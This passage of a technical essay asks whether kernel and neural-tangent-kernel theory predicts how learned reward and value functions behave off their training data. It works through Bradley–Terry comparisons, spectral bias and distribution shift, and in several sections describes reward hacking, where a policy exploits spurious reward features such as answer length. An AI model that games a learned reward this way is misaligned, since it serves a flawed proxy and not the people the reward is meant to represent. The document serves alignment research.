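# Does the simplicity bias of kernel regression predict how learned reward and value functions generalise out of distribution?

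## Learned rewards, learned values and the question about kernels

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good an output is. Developers usually train one on pairs of answers in which a person or another AI system has picked the better one. They then train a second network, the policy, to produce answers that score highly. Kernel regression is an older and much simpler way to fit a function to data, and an exact theory describes which functions it learns easily. Very wide neural networks can behave like kernel regression, so some alignment researchers have hoped that this theory would predict how a learned reward behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

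If the better answer in every training comparison is also the longer one, a function that measures quality and a function that counts words fit the comparisons equally well. A long, bad answer would get a low score from the first function and a high score from the second. The score that the trained reward model gives this answer therefore depends on which function the network tends to settle on when several fit. Machine-learning researchers call this tendency an inductive bias, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes it in Bayesian terms as a choice of prior over functions.

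In three public sets of real comparisons, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that the longer answer had won in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs. Always choosing the longer answer would get more than a third of these pairs wrong, so the data do contain evidence against that rule. Yet when their reward models were confidently wrong about a training pair, they had nearly always favoured the longer answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as other such shortcuts. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found in *One Bias After Another* that several newer reward models give long answers lower scores.

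### Scores from comparisons, values from rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry rule, which turns two scores into a probability. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂ with scores R(x, y₁) and R(x, y₂),

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)].

Only the difference between the scores matters. A lead of 1 means y₁ wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts R to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to every answer's score on a given prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a spurious feature can also be indistinguishable from one that matters. This ambiguity is more troublesome, and a larger sample does not by itself resolve it.

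A reward model of this kind rates a finished answer. A value function estimates the total future reward from a state, with later rewards counting for less. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)],

where r is the reward for the next step, s′ is the state that follows, E is an average over what may happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Take a corridor in which only the last step pays, with a reward of 1, and let γ be 0.9. The state one step from the end has value 1, the state before it 0.9, and the state before that 0.81.

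Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains a network towards the right-hand side of this equation, using the network's current estimate of V(s′). If the training data hardly cover s′, the training target depends on an extrapolated value, and any error in that value can spread back to states that the data cover well.

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post from an alignment training programme, opens with an agent trained on game levels where a coin always lies at the far end. Going to the coin and going to the end earn the same reward in training, so the training data is ambiguous, as in the long-answer case. Once someone moves the coin, the two goals lead to different places, and the agent's behaviour depends on its prior. A value function trained on those levels could likewise assign high value to being near the coin or to being near the end.

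### Similarity, frequency and simplicity

A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression looks for the function f that keeps two quantities small together: the squared error on the training labels, and a penalty on the complexity of f, which the kernel itself defines. A number λ, the ridge, sets the weight of the penalty. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, work from this definition. The solution is a formula:

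f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y.

Here k(x) lists the similarities between the new input and each training input, K is the table of similarities among the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and y lists the labels. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities. The matrix inverse corrects for overlap, so ten near-copies of one answer do not count ten times.

A small version of the long-answer case shows how this formula works. Suppose there are two training answers, a long good one with label +1 and a short bad one with label −1. Each has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the other, and the ridge is zero. The prediction for any new answer is then its similarity to the long good answer minus its similarity to the short bad one. Under a kernel that gives length a large weight, a long bad answer might have similarity 0.6 to the long good answer and 0.3 to the short bad one, so its predicted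 score is +0.3. Under a kernel that gives quality the larger weight, the two similarities are swapped and the score is −0.3. An answer that resembles neither gets 0, the prior's value before any data. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* asks the same question about photographs, namely whether a trained network treats a lion in the snow as closer to a husky in the snow or to a lion in grass.

A kernel and a training distribution together split any target function into independent components called eigenfunctions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. Kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn the components with large eigenvalues. For common kernels and evenly spread inputs, these are the low-frequency components.

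Frequency here means how quickly a function rises and falls as its input changes. On a graph of score against answer length, from 0 to 1,000 words, a slow wave might rise and fall once over the whole range, while a fast wave rises and falls every ten words. Samples taken every fifty words are enough to trace the slow wave, but they all land at the same point in the fast wave's cycle, so a flat line fits them equally well. Given those samples, kernel regression with a smooth kernel returns something close to the flat line. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, note that for the RBF kernel, whose similarity fades smoothly with distance, the low eigenvalues belong to high-frequency functions. Kernel regression's preference for components with large eigenvalues is called spectral bias.

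"Simple" in this sense can differ a good deal from simple in the everyday sense. The parity function, which reports whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, takes one line of code. But its output flips whenever any single bit flips, and it is hard for neural networks to learn. The strength of the preference for simplicity can also be adjusted. In a toy regression, Lavie and colleagues fit curves with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of increasing degree, and make the preference for low degrees stronger or weaker by rescaling the family. A claim about simplicity bias therefore means little without a stated measure of simplicity and the coordinates in which it applies, and neither is obvious for a reward model that reads text.

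### How a wide network comes to act as a kernel

The bridge from networks to kernels is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For a network f(x; θ) with parameters θ and starting values θ₀, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀),

the inner product of the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters at two inputs. It measures how far a small training step that raises the output at x′ also raises the output at x.

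The argument runs as follows. Near its starting point, a network's output is roughly a straight-line function of its parameters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

If this approximation held throughout training, fitting the network would be linear regression on the fixed features ∇f(x; θ₀). With squared error and small steps, that amounts to kernel regression with the NTK. The approximation holds in a very wide network because so many parameters contribute to the output that each needs to change only slightly. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width, under a suitable scaling of the weights, the NTK doesn't depend on the random starting values and stays constant during training. In their experiments, the kernel of a network 500 units wide grew visibly over 200 training steps, while the kernel of one 10,000 units wide hardly changed.

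Their formula for the fully trained network adds to the kernel prediction a remnant of the random function the network computed before training. This remnant vanishes at the training inputs but not elsewhere. Two wide networks that differ only in their random initialisation will therefore give the same outputs on the training data but can score a long, bad answer differently. The NTK determines the average prediction over many initialisations. The spread around that average also depends on a second kernel, which describes how the outputs of untrained networks vary between initialisations.

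Training in which the NTK barely changes is called lazy training, a name introduced in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018). That paper showed that lazy training can result not only from making a network very wide but also from multiplying a model's output by a large constant, provided the output starts near zero. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) repeats one of its demonstrations, in which a network of 200 units is trained to match a network of three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the three directions that the target network uses. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely move, although the error still falls.

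The clustering is an instance of feature learning, in which the network's internal representation changes to suit the task and the kernel changes with it. The lazy and rich regimes lie on a continuum. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives a single "richness" setting that moves a finite-width network smoothly from one to the other. The boundary also depends partly on how feature learning is defined, since *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a sense in which features evolve even in the lazy regime. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) takes the more common view that a kernel that never changes cannot capture feature learning.

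### Why the inputs leave the training data

For many uses of machine learning, behaviour on strange inputs is a side issue, because strange inputs are rare. Learned rewards and values are different, because the training of a policy goes looking for them. The usual method maximises the learned reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard solution:

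new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(R/β).

With β at 0.1, an answer whose score is too high by 0.7 becomes about 1,100 times more likely, relative to the other answers, than its true quality warrants. An answer that the reference policy almost never wrote can therefore dominate the new policy's output because of an error in its score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

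In the long-answer case, optimisation moved the policy's answers from below the average length in the reward model's training data to well above it. Answers in WebGPT, one of the sets of comparisons that Singhal and colleagues used, averaged 169 tokens (words or pieces of words). The policy's answers were about 100 tokens long before optimisation and about 230 afterwards. Optimisation affects value functions similarly, since an agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value will favour actions whose value the network overestimates.

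### Three claims

The hope that kernel theory will help with all this runs together three claims, which can fail separately.

The *order claim* is that the kernel gives the order in which a learner picks up the components of a target. Canatar and colleagues derived learning curves from this idea, and the curves closely matched kernel regression on images of handwritten digits. But the error they calculate is an average over inputs drawn from the training distribution. That distribution hardly ever produces the long, bad answer, so a theory can be exactly right about the average and still carry almost no information about that answer.

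The *off-data claim* is that the kernel also gives the function's values where data are missing. For true kernel regression, these values can be calculated, because the prediction formula returns a number for every input. It is less clear whether a general preference for low frequencies is enough to predict them. In the miniature example, the sign of the prediction depended on how the kernel weighted length against quality, and knowing that low frequencies are learned first would not have been enough to determine it.

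The *transfer claim* is that real reward and value networks behave enough like a fixed kernel for either prediction to be useful. The evidence is mixed. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks, a standard design for images, performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, and Lavie and colleagues observe that networks in practice often operate far from the kernel limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists transfer and robustness among the things NTK theory does not fully explain. However, reward models usually start from a language model that has already done most of its training, and Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning such a model is close to linear. If so, a kernel may describe the fine-tuning well, but it would be the kernel of the pretrained network, whose measure of similarity comes from its earlier training and need not favour low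 frequencies in any coordinates a person would choose. There are two further mismatches with kernel regression, even if the network is perfectly lazy. The Bradley–Terry rule does not lead to squared error, and in TD learning the targets change as the network learns.

Mathematical analysis can test the order and off-data claims for a fixed kernel. Testing the transfer claim requires experiments on trained networks and audits of reward models that developers use.

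## What a fixed kernel predicts on and off the training data

For a fixed kernel, the order claim and the off-data claim are both mathematical. The order claim is well supported by a formula for how much of each component a learner picks up from a given number of examples. For the off-data claim, a second formula gives the error on inputs that were rare in training, but predictions on inputs that never appeared in training depend on properties of the kernel that the training data cannot test.

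### Splitting a reward into components

The eigenfunctions φᵢ and eigenvalues ηᵢ of a kernel K are the solutions of

∫ K(x, x′) φᵢ(x′) p(x′) dx′ = ηᵢ φᵢ(x),

where p is the distribution of the training inputs. The left-hand side replaces the value of φᵢ at x with a sum over training inputs, each weighted by its similarity to x. This smearing changes the shape of most functions. An eigenfunction keeps its shape and changes only in size, by the factor ηᵢ. If a function hardly varies among inputs that the kernel treats as similar, it survives the smearing and has a large eigenvalue. If it swings up and down among them, the highs and lows cancel and the eigenvalue is small.

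On the training distribution, the eigenfunctions are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. A target function f* can therefore be written as Σ aᵢφᵢ(x), where aᵢ² measures how much component i contributes. Because p appears in the equation, the same kernel has different eigenfunctions on different data.

Most of what follows uses a two-dimensional example of the linear model that Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) solve exactly in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*. Each answer has two features, x₁ and x₂, which average zero and vary independently in the training data. x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 0.01, so x₂ is rarely far outside the range −0.1 to 0.1. The true reward is x₁ + x₂, and the kernel is the product x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. The eigenfunctions are x₁ and 10x₂, and their eigenvalues equal the two variances, 1 and 0.01. The true reward weights both features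 equally, but x₂ produces only about 1% of the reward's variance in training.

### The order of learning

Suppose that training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent in infinitely small steps, on the squared error over n examples. Let r(x) be the current prediction at x minus the true value. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, start from the equation for how this error changes:

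dr(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) r(xⱼ).

An error at a training input xⱼ moves the prediction at x in proportion to the similarity between the two. The equation holds at every x, including inputs outside the training set. With very many examples, the sum turns into the integral that defines the eigenfunctions. If cᵢ is the amount of φᵢ in the error, the equation separates into dcᵢ/dt = −ηᵢcᵢ for each component, and so

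cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) exp(−ηᵢt).

Time t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. In the example, by t = 5 the error in x₁ has fallen below 1% of its starting value, while the error in x₂ is still at 95%. The error in x₂ takes until about t = 69 to halve, and stopping training then would give the reward x₁ + 0.5x₂.

This derivation assumes infinite width and infinite data. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved a version for two-layer networks of finite width with ReLU units, which output positive inputs unchanged and zero otherwise. They showed that training error shrinks along each group of leading components at a rate set by the group's eigenvalues. Bowman and Montúfar extended the result beyond the training set and to deep networks, including convolutional ones, whose width needs to grow only in proportion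 to the number of samples.

"Outside the training set" in their title refers to new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and the theorem bounds an average error over that distribution. The bound applies only up to a stopping time, since the kernel of a real network changes later in training. The width that the proof requires for learning a component grows as the inverse eighth power of its eigenvalue, so an eigenvalue ten times smaller multiplies the required width by a hundred million. This width is a sufficient condition, and real networks may well follow the kernel at far smaller widths, but the theorem gives little assurance about components with small eigenvalues.

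### How much of each component a finite sample captures

The same ordering appears when training runs to the end on a limited sample. Canatar and colleagues calculated the function that kernel regression returns on average over random training sets of size P:

average f(x) = Σᵢ [Pηᵢ / (Pηᵢ + κ)] aᵢφᵢ(x).

The fraction in brackets is the part of component i that the fit keeps. It is close to 1 when Pηᵢ is much larger than κ, one half when they are equal, and close to 0 when Pηᵢ is much smaller. The number κ is the same for every component and solves

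κ = λ + Σᵢ κηᵢ / (Pηᵢ + κ),

where λ is the ridge. For a component that the data have already pinned down, the term in the sum is about κ/P, which is small. For a component that the data cannot yet resolve, it is about ηᵢ. So κ is roughly the ridge plus the eigenvalues of everything still out of reach.

The unresolved components act like a ridge because a kernel with many fast components can fit a single label by putting a narrow bump at that input, which has little effect on the prediction elsewhere. Each label then has less influence on the slow components, as it would under a larger penalty. A wide network trained with no explicit penalty therefore still has a positive κ. Canatar and colleagues also found that the unresolved part of the target acts as noise on the part the learner is currently fitting, and that the implicit ridge is larger for deep ReLU networks than for shallow ones.

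In the two-feature example, P = 100 and a ridge of about 0.985 make κ equal to 1. The fit keeps 100/101 of the first component and 1/2 of the second, so the learned reward is 0.99x₁ + 0.5x₂ on average, nearly the same function that early stopping gave. With no ridge and no label noise, two examples would normally be enough to recover both weights exactly, because this kernel lacks the many other components that would contribute to κ in a kernel rich enough to be useful on text.

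How quickly the total error falls depends on where the target puts its weight. Canatar and colleagues measure this with the share of the target that lies in the first k components,

C(k) = (a₁² + … + aₖ²) / (a₁² + a₂² + …),

and call it task-model alignment. If one target has a higher C(k) than another at every k, with the same kernel and inputs, its error relative to its size is lower at every sample size. They tried this on handwritten digits with the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. The eigenvalues for telling 0s from 1s were very similar to those for telling 8s from 9s, yet the error on the first task fell much faster. The difference was in the targets, since the 0-or-1 label had more of its weight in the leading components. A reward whose length-related part sits in the leading components, with the rest of quality scattered over small ones, would in the same way mostly measure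 length until the labels became plentiful.

The formulas come from the replica method of statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, but they match simulations closely. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) credits three later papers, all from 2024, by Cheng and Montanari, by Misiakiewicz and Saeed, and by Defilippis and colleagues, with proving that quantities of this kind settle around fixed values under stated assumptions about the kernel's components. The order claim is therefore about as secure as any in learning theory for inputs drawn from the training distribution.

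### When a large eigenvalue means a low frequency

Frequency enters through symmetry, not through the derivation. Suppose the training inputs lie evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs. Convolving a sine wave with this kernel changes only the wave's amplitude, because the kernel has the same shape around every point on the circle. Sines and cosines are therefore the eigenfunctions, and the eigenvalue of each wave is the amount of that frequency in the kernel. For a smooth, bump-shaped kernel, this amount shrinks as the frequency rises.

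For a two-layer ReLU network on the circle, the kernel's eigenvalue falls as the inverse square of the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long to learn. On a high-dimensional sphere, spherical harmonics replace waves, and their degree replaces frequency. Canatar and colleagues show that learning the harmonics of degree k takes on the order of Dᵏ samples in D dimensions. With 100 input dimensions, the linear part of a target takes roughly a hundred samples, the quadratic part ten thousand and the cubic part a million.

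Symmetry alone does not favour low frequencies. The kernel cos(x − x′) + cos 2(x − x′) + … + cos N(x − x′) depends only on the difference between inputs, but it weights its N frequencies equally, so they all have the same eigenvalue and kernel regression learns them at the same pace.

Uneven data break the link in another way. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) worked out the eigenfunctions of a two-layer ReLU network's tangent kernel for data spread unevenly around a circle, in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*. Each eigenfunction's local frequency is proportional to the square root of the data density. The time needed to learn a wave of frequency k grows as k² divided by the density. Where data are a hundredth as dense, a wave therefore takes about as long to learn as one with ten times the frequency takes in the dense region.

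Basri and colleagues illustrate this with a target made of a slow wave plus a fast one, sampled densely in one half of the input range and sparsely in the other. The network fitted the slow wave well in the sparse half only after 40 passes over the data, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave in the dense half. Early stopping is a common defence against noisy labels, since noise tends to be high-frequency. But here, a network trained long enough to learn the broad trend where data are scarce has also fitted the noise where data are plentiful. A reward model that behaved this way would be slow to learn even a simple rule about long, bad answers if the comparisons contained few of them.

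The spread of the data matters as well as its density. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, studied kernels that treat all directions alike, on data that vary more in some directions than in others. They found that the eigenfunctions are well approximated by Hermite polynomials in the main directions of variation. Each eigenvalue is a coefficient that depends on the polynomial's total degree, multiplied by the variance of each direction raised to the polynomial's degree in that direction.

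If two directions in the data have variances 1 and 0.01, and the coefficient for degree two is a tenth of the one for degree one, then a quadratic function of the wide direction has an eigenvalue ten times that of a linear function of the narrow direction. Kernel regression therefore learns the quadratic function first. The approximation is accurate enough on several real image datasets that Karkada and colleagues could predict learning curves from the covariance of the pixels and a polynomial decomposition of the labels, without computing the kernel's eigenfunctions.

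Kernel regression still learns lower-degree targets first on real images when the inputs are suitably prepared. In *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, Lavie and Ringel (2024) compressed three image collections to 18 dimensions, scaled every image vector to the same length and trained kernel regression on random linear, quadratic and quartic targets. On all three collections, it learned the linear targets first, then the quadratic, then the quartic.

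They also give an example in which the training data make parity, a function that is normally hard to learn, easy to fit. The parity of a string of +1s and −1s is the product of its entries. If every training string has an even length and all its entries are equal, the product is always +1, so a learner that predicts the constant 1 makes no errors. That prediction is wrong for a string with a single flipped entry. The low training error would therefore suggest that the learner had mastered parity when it had learned nothing about it. For this reason, Lavie and Ringel evaluate the learned function on a second, more symmetrical distribution, and show that the number of samples needed to score well on parity there grows exponentially with the length of the string.

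### Inputs that training made rare

Moving to a different test distribution leaves the learned function as it was and changes only where its errors count. Let

mᵢ = aᵢκ / (Pηᵢ + κ)

be the part of component i that the average fit leaves out, and let p′ be the distribution of the new inputs. The expected squared error that Canatar and colleagues derive can be written as

E = Σᵢⱼ mᵢ Oᵢⱼ mⱼ + [v′/(1 − v)] (σ² + Σᵢ mᵢ²), with Oᵢⱼ = ∫ φᵢ(x) φⱼ(x) p′(x) dx.

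The first sum is the squared bias, or the error of the average fit. The rest is the variance, or how much fits to different training sets differ. In the variance, σ² is the noise in the labels, v is the sum of Pηᵢ²/(Pηᵢ + κ)² over all components, and v′ is the same sum with each term multiplied by Oᵢᵢ.

The overlap matrix, with entries Oᵢⱼ, captures the whole effect of the shift. If the new inputs follow the training distribution, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the part of each component that the learner missed counts once. If the diagonal entry Oᵢᵢ is 100, component i is, in mean square, a hundred times larger on the new inputs than in training, so its missed part counts a hundred times. A nonzero entry off the diagonal means that two components that were uncorrelated in training are correlated on the new inputs, so their missed parts can add up or cancel.

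In the two-feature example, the missing part of the reward is about 0.01x₁ + 0.5x₂. On the training distribution, the squared bias is 0.0099² × 1 + 0.5² × 0.01, or about 0.0026. The true reward has a total variance of 1.01, so the learned reward accounts for about 99.7% of it, and a developer who checked it on held-out data from the same distribution would have little reason to worry. If both features instead vary equally, with variance 1, the overlap matrix has 1 and 100 on its diagonal, and the squared bias rises to about 0.25, nearly a hundred times larger. Label noise also adds to the error, but its contribution grows less. Noise of variance 0.1 adds about 0.001 in training and 0.026 after the shift, roughly twenty times as much.

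An average still understates the problem if a policy maximises the learned reward. The option (1, −1.5) has a true reward of −0.5, but its learned reward is 0.99 − 0.75, or about +0.24. The option (0.2, 0) has a true reward of 0.2 and a learned reward of 0.198. The policy would therefore pick the first option, even though it is harmful. That option's second feature lies fifteen standard deviations from the training average, so no held-out test set of ordinary size would contain anything like it.

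More data of the same kind help, but slowly. With the ridge held fixed, the average score of the harmful option turns negative at about 200 examples, and the weight on x₂ reaches 0.99 only at nearly 10,000. If x₂ had not varied in training, its eigenvalue would be zero and its weight would stay at zero whatever the sample size. Canatar and colleagues found that when training examples are few, leaving weakly relevant directions out of the inputs can lower the error, because the learner has fewer weights to estimate. However, it also leaves an error that no further data of that kind will remove.

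They tested the formula on 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s, labelled −1 and +1, using a fully connected ReLU network of depth 3 with 2,000 units per layer and kernel regression with the network's tangent kernel. The training distribution weighted all the images equally. The test distribution weighted the same images differently, with weights adjusted by gradient descent to minimise the predicted error, then by gradient ascent to maximise it. In each case, both the trained networks and kernel regression closely followed the predicted curves.

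The first of these shifts reduced the error below its level on the training distribution, so a shift in the inputs can help as well as hurt. It helps when the new distribution favours inputs on which the missing parts are small. In the two-feature example, a test distribution in which x₂ hardly varies would cut the squared bias from 0.0026 to 0.0001. When the search for helpful weights ran for longer, the test distribution shrank towards a single image. The experiment also included images that the kernel had classified correctly before noise was added to them. The search for a harmful distribution put much more weight on these images than the search for a helpful one did.

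The formula's agreement with the digit test is impressive, but the test mostly reweighted images that could have appeared in training. It shows that the formula handles rare inputs well, but gives little evidence about inputs unlike the training images.

Using it also requires knowing the test distribution. When a policy maximises a learned reward, that distribution depends on the reward's errors, so nobody can specify it beforehand.

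Worst-case guarantees have a similar limit. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) describes a result by Ma and colleagues for kernel regression on shifted inputs. The error falls with sample size at close to the best possible rate if the kernel can express the target and no input is more than some fixed number of times as likely under the new distribution as under the training distribution. If the new distribution includes inputs that training could never have produced, that ratio is infinite for them and the guarantee doesn't apply.

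### Inputs that training never produced

The overlap matrix needs the value of each eigenfunction at the new inputs. Dividing the defining equation by ηᵢ supplies it:

φᵢ(x) = (1/ηᵢ) ∫ K(x, x′) φᵢ(x′) p(x′) dx′.

The integral runs only over training inputs x′, but x can be any input, so the kernel extends each eigenfunction to the whole input space. However, the extension uses the similarity between x and the training inputs, and the eigenvalues and learning curve don't constrain that similarity when x is outside the training data.

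In the long-answer case, two kernels can agree on all the training data and make opposite predictions elsewhere. Let L be an answer's length and Q its quality, both measured from their averages, and suppose that L equals Q in every training answer. The kernel LL′ depends only on length, and the kernel QQ′ only on quality. Both give identical similarities on the training data, so they have the same eigenvalues, eigenfunctions and learning curve there, and with enough labels both fit the true reward Q perfectly. For a long, bad answer with L = 1 and Q = −1, the first kernel predicts +1 and the second −1. Both learned functions are linear, so a preference for smoothness or low frequency does not favour either.

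Familiar kernels differ just as widely. Suppose the true function is f(x) = x and the training data are plentiful and noise-free, with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. All the kernels below can fit these data closely.

| Kernel | Prediction at x = 10.4 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 10.4 |
| Gaussian, with a width of 1 | about 0 |
| Periodic, with a period of 2 | about 0.4 |
| Tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network | about 10.4 |

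The Gaussian kernel's predictions return to zero far from the data because they are weighted sums of similarities that shrink quickly with distance. For a width of 1, the similarity is exp(−distance²/2), which is about 0.01 at a distance of 3 and about 0.000004 at a distance of 5. As Lavie and Ringel note, kernel ridge regression makes the same predictions as Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method in which the kernel describes the functions one expects before seeing data. Zero is the average of those functions, the prior mean.

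Whether it is safe to fall back on a prior mean of zero depends on whether zero is above or below the familiar scores, which smoothness does not determine. If ordinary answers score around 2, a policy that maximises the score will not choose an unfamiliar answer that scores 0. But if every step in a task gives a reward of −1, so that the true value of every state is negative, a value function with a Gaussian kernel would assign about 0 to a state unlike any in its data and rank it above all the familiar ones.

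For ReLU networks without bias terms, by contrast, the tangent kernel is the length of x times the length of x′ times a function of the angle between them. Moving x outwards along a ray from the origin increases its length but leaves its angle to every training input unchanged, so the prediction grows in proportion to the length of x. Canatar and colleagues conclude that if the test inputs lie on a sphere with twice the radius of the training sphere, the expected squared error is four times as large.

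Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that, for two-layer ReLU networks in the lazy regime, the slope of the prediction along any ray approaches a constant, and the remaining discrepancy shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. They then trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and found that a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training range. So the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. Networks with tanh units, which level off at both ends, could extrapolate a tanh target but not the others.

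A linear target is the favourable case, but even then extrapolation depends on the training inputs. Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough samples, the network recovers a linear target everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they fixed one input feature at a constant, or allowed some features only one sign, the errors outside the data were much larger. They connect this to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts, the training images lack the combinations that would separate the animal from the background. Similarly, comparisons in which the good answers are always long lack the examples that would separate quality from length.

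Because a ReLU network of this kind extrapolates linearly, a learned reward that rises with answer length over the training range can keep rising for answers of any length, long after the extra length stops benefiting readers. The theorem covers plain networks on numerical inputs. It does not carry over directly to language models, because they rescale their internal activations at every layer.

Even when a kernel can represent the correct extension beyond the training data, regression may need a lot of data to learn it. Canatar and colleagues used a periodic kernel to fit a periodic target, with training inputs drawn evenly from a limited interval. One sample per frequency in the kernel was enough to fit the target inside the interval. Fitting it outside took about 250 per frequency, because several components hardly varied over the interval and had eigenvalues close to zero. The choice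 of kernel therefore determines the prediction outside the support of the data, and a smooth kernel can give a prediction that is both unsafe and wrong.

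## Theory of reward models: comparisons, optimisation and learned features

The formulas for a fixed kernel require a numerical label for every training input. Most reward models instead learn from choices between two answers, which changes the kernel, the loss and which components the model can learn.

### A kernel on pairs

Let a and b be two answers, each paired with its prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, comparisons train the reward model R only through the difference D(a, b) = R(a) − R(b).

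A kernel for R implies a kernel for D. Any kernel is an inner product of two feature lists, K(a, a′) = φ(a)·φ(a′), and kernel regression returns a reward of the form w·φ(a). The difference between two rewards is w·[φ(a) − φ(b)], which has the same form with φ(a) − φ(b) as the features. Multiplying out the inner product of two such lists gives the kernel on pairs:

K_pair[(a, b), (a′, b′)] = K(a, a′) − K(a, b′) − K(b, a′) + K(b, b′).

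Two comparisons are similar under this kernel if their answers differ in similar ways. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) derives the same formula from a Gaussian process prior on R. Swapping a and b flips the sign of D, so the predicted probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1.

*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) points out that the kernel also makes preferences transitive. Suppose people choose answer A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score.

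With comparisons, the order of learning depends on how answers to the same prompt differ. In the two-feature example, the eigenvalues were the variances of the features, 1 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂. With comparisons, the eigenvalues are the variances of the differences between answers, which are twice the variances within a prompt. If x₁ is length, most of its variance may lie between prompts, because legal questions get long answers and arithmetic questions get short ones. If 90% of it does, and x₂ varies only within prompts, the eigenvalues are 0.2 and 0.02. Their ratio falls from 100 to 10, although the distribution of individual answers is unchanged.

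### The part of the reward that comparisons cannot reach

Suppose K contains a term K_prompt(x, x′) that depends only on the prompts. When both answers in each comparison share a prompt, this term contributes K_prompt(x, x′) × (1 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 0 to the kernel on pairs. A component such as "answers to medical questions score two points higher" therefore has an eigenvalue of zero on comparisons. The reward model cannot learn it from any number of comparisons, even if it is the lowest-frequency function in the kernel and the first that regression on numerical scores would learn.

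The prior then determines the offset between prompts. K_prompt contributes nothing to kernel regression that starts from zero, but the weights learned within prompts also affect score differences between prompts. If training has put a positive weight on length, prompts that call for long answers will get higher scores on average, although the comparisons provide no evidence about whether they should. A wide network also keeps part of its random initial function, which can add to the offset.

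Statisticians usually set the missing constant by convention. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all items to sum to zero. One such constraint is enough if comparisons link all the items, but reward-model data form a separate group for each prompt, so each prompt would need its own. The offset doesn't affect how a developer ranks answers to a single prompt, but it can cause errors if the developer discards every answer below a fixed score, whatever the prompt.

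Within a prompt, comparisons determine more, but only for the kinds of pairs that people compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the average weights each pair by how often it is compared in the data. If some set of scores can reproduce the true probabilities, training with unlimited data recovers those probabilities on the compared pairs, but the result does not cover other pairs.

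Pukdee and colleagues also worked out the score when winners and losers come independently from two sources, with probabilities p₊ and p₋:

R(x, y) = log [p₊(y given x) / p₋(y given x)].

This matters when developers take the winners from a strong model and the losers from a weak one, because the best possible score then detects which model wrote the answer. If the strong model uses bullet points twice as often, and bullets are unrelated to anything else in the answer, they add log 2 (about 0.7) to the score even if they don't help readers. For an answer that neither model would ever write, the ratio of the two models' probabilities is zero divided by zero, so the score again comes from the prior.

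### Logistic loss

Canatar and colleagues derived their learning curves for squared error, but Bradley–Terry training minimises −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. This is logistic regression on differences between answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) warns, however, that the classical theory does not carry over directly when a single network scores every prompt and answer.

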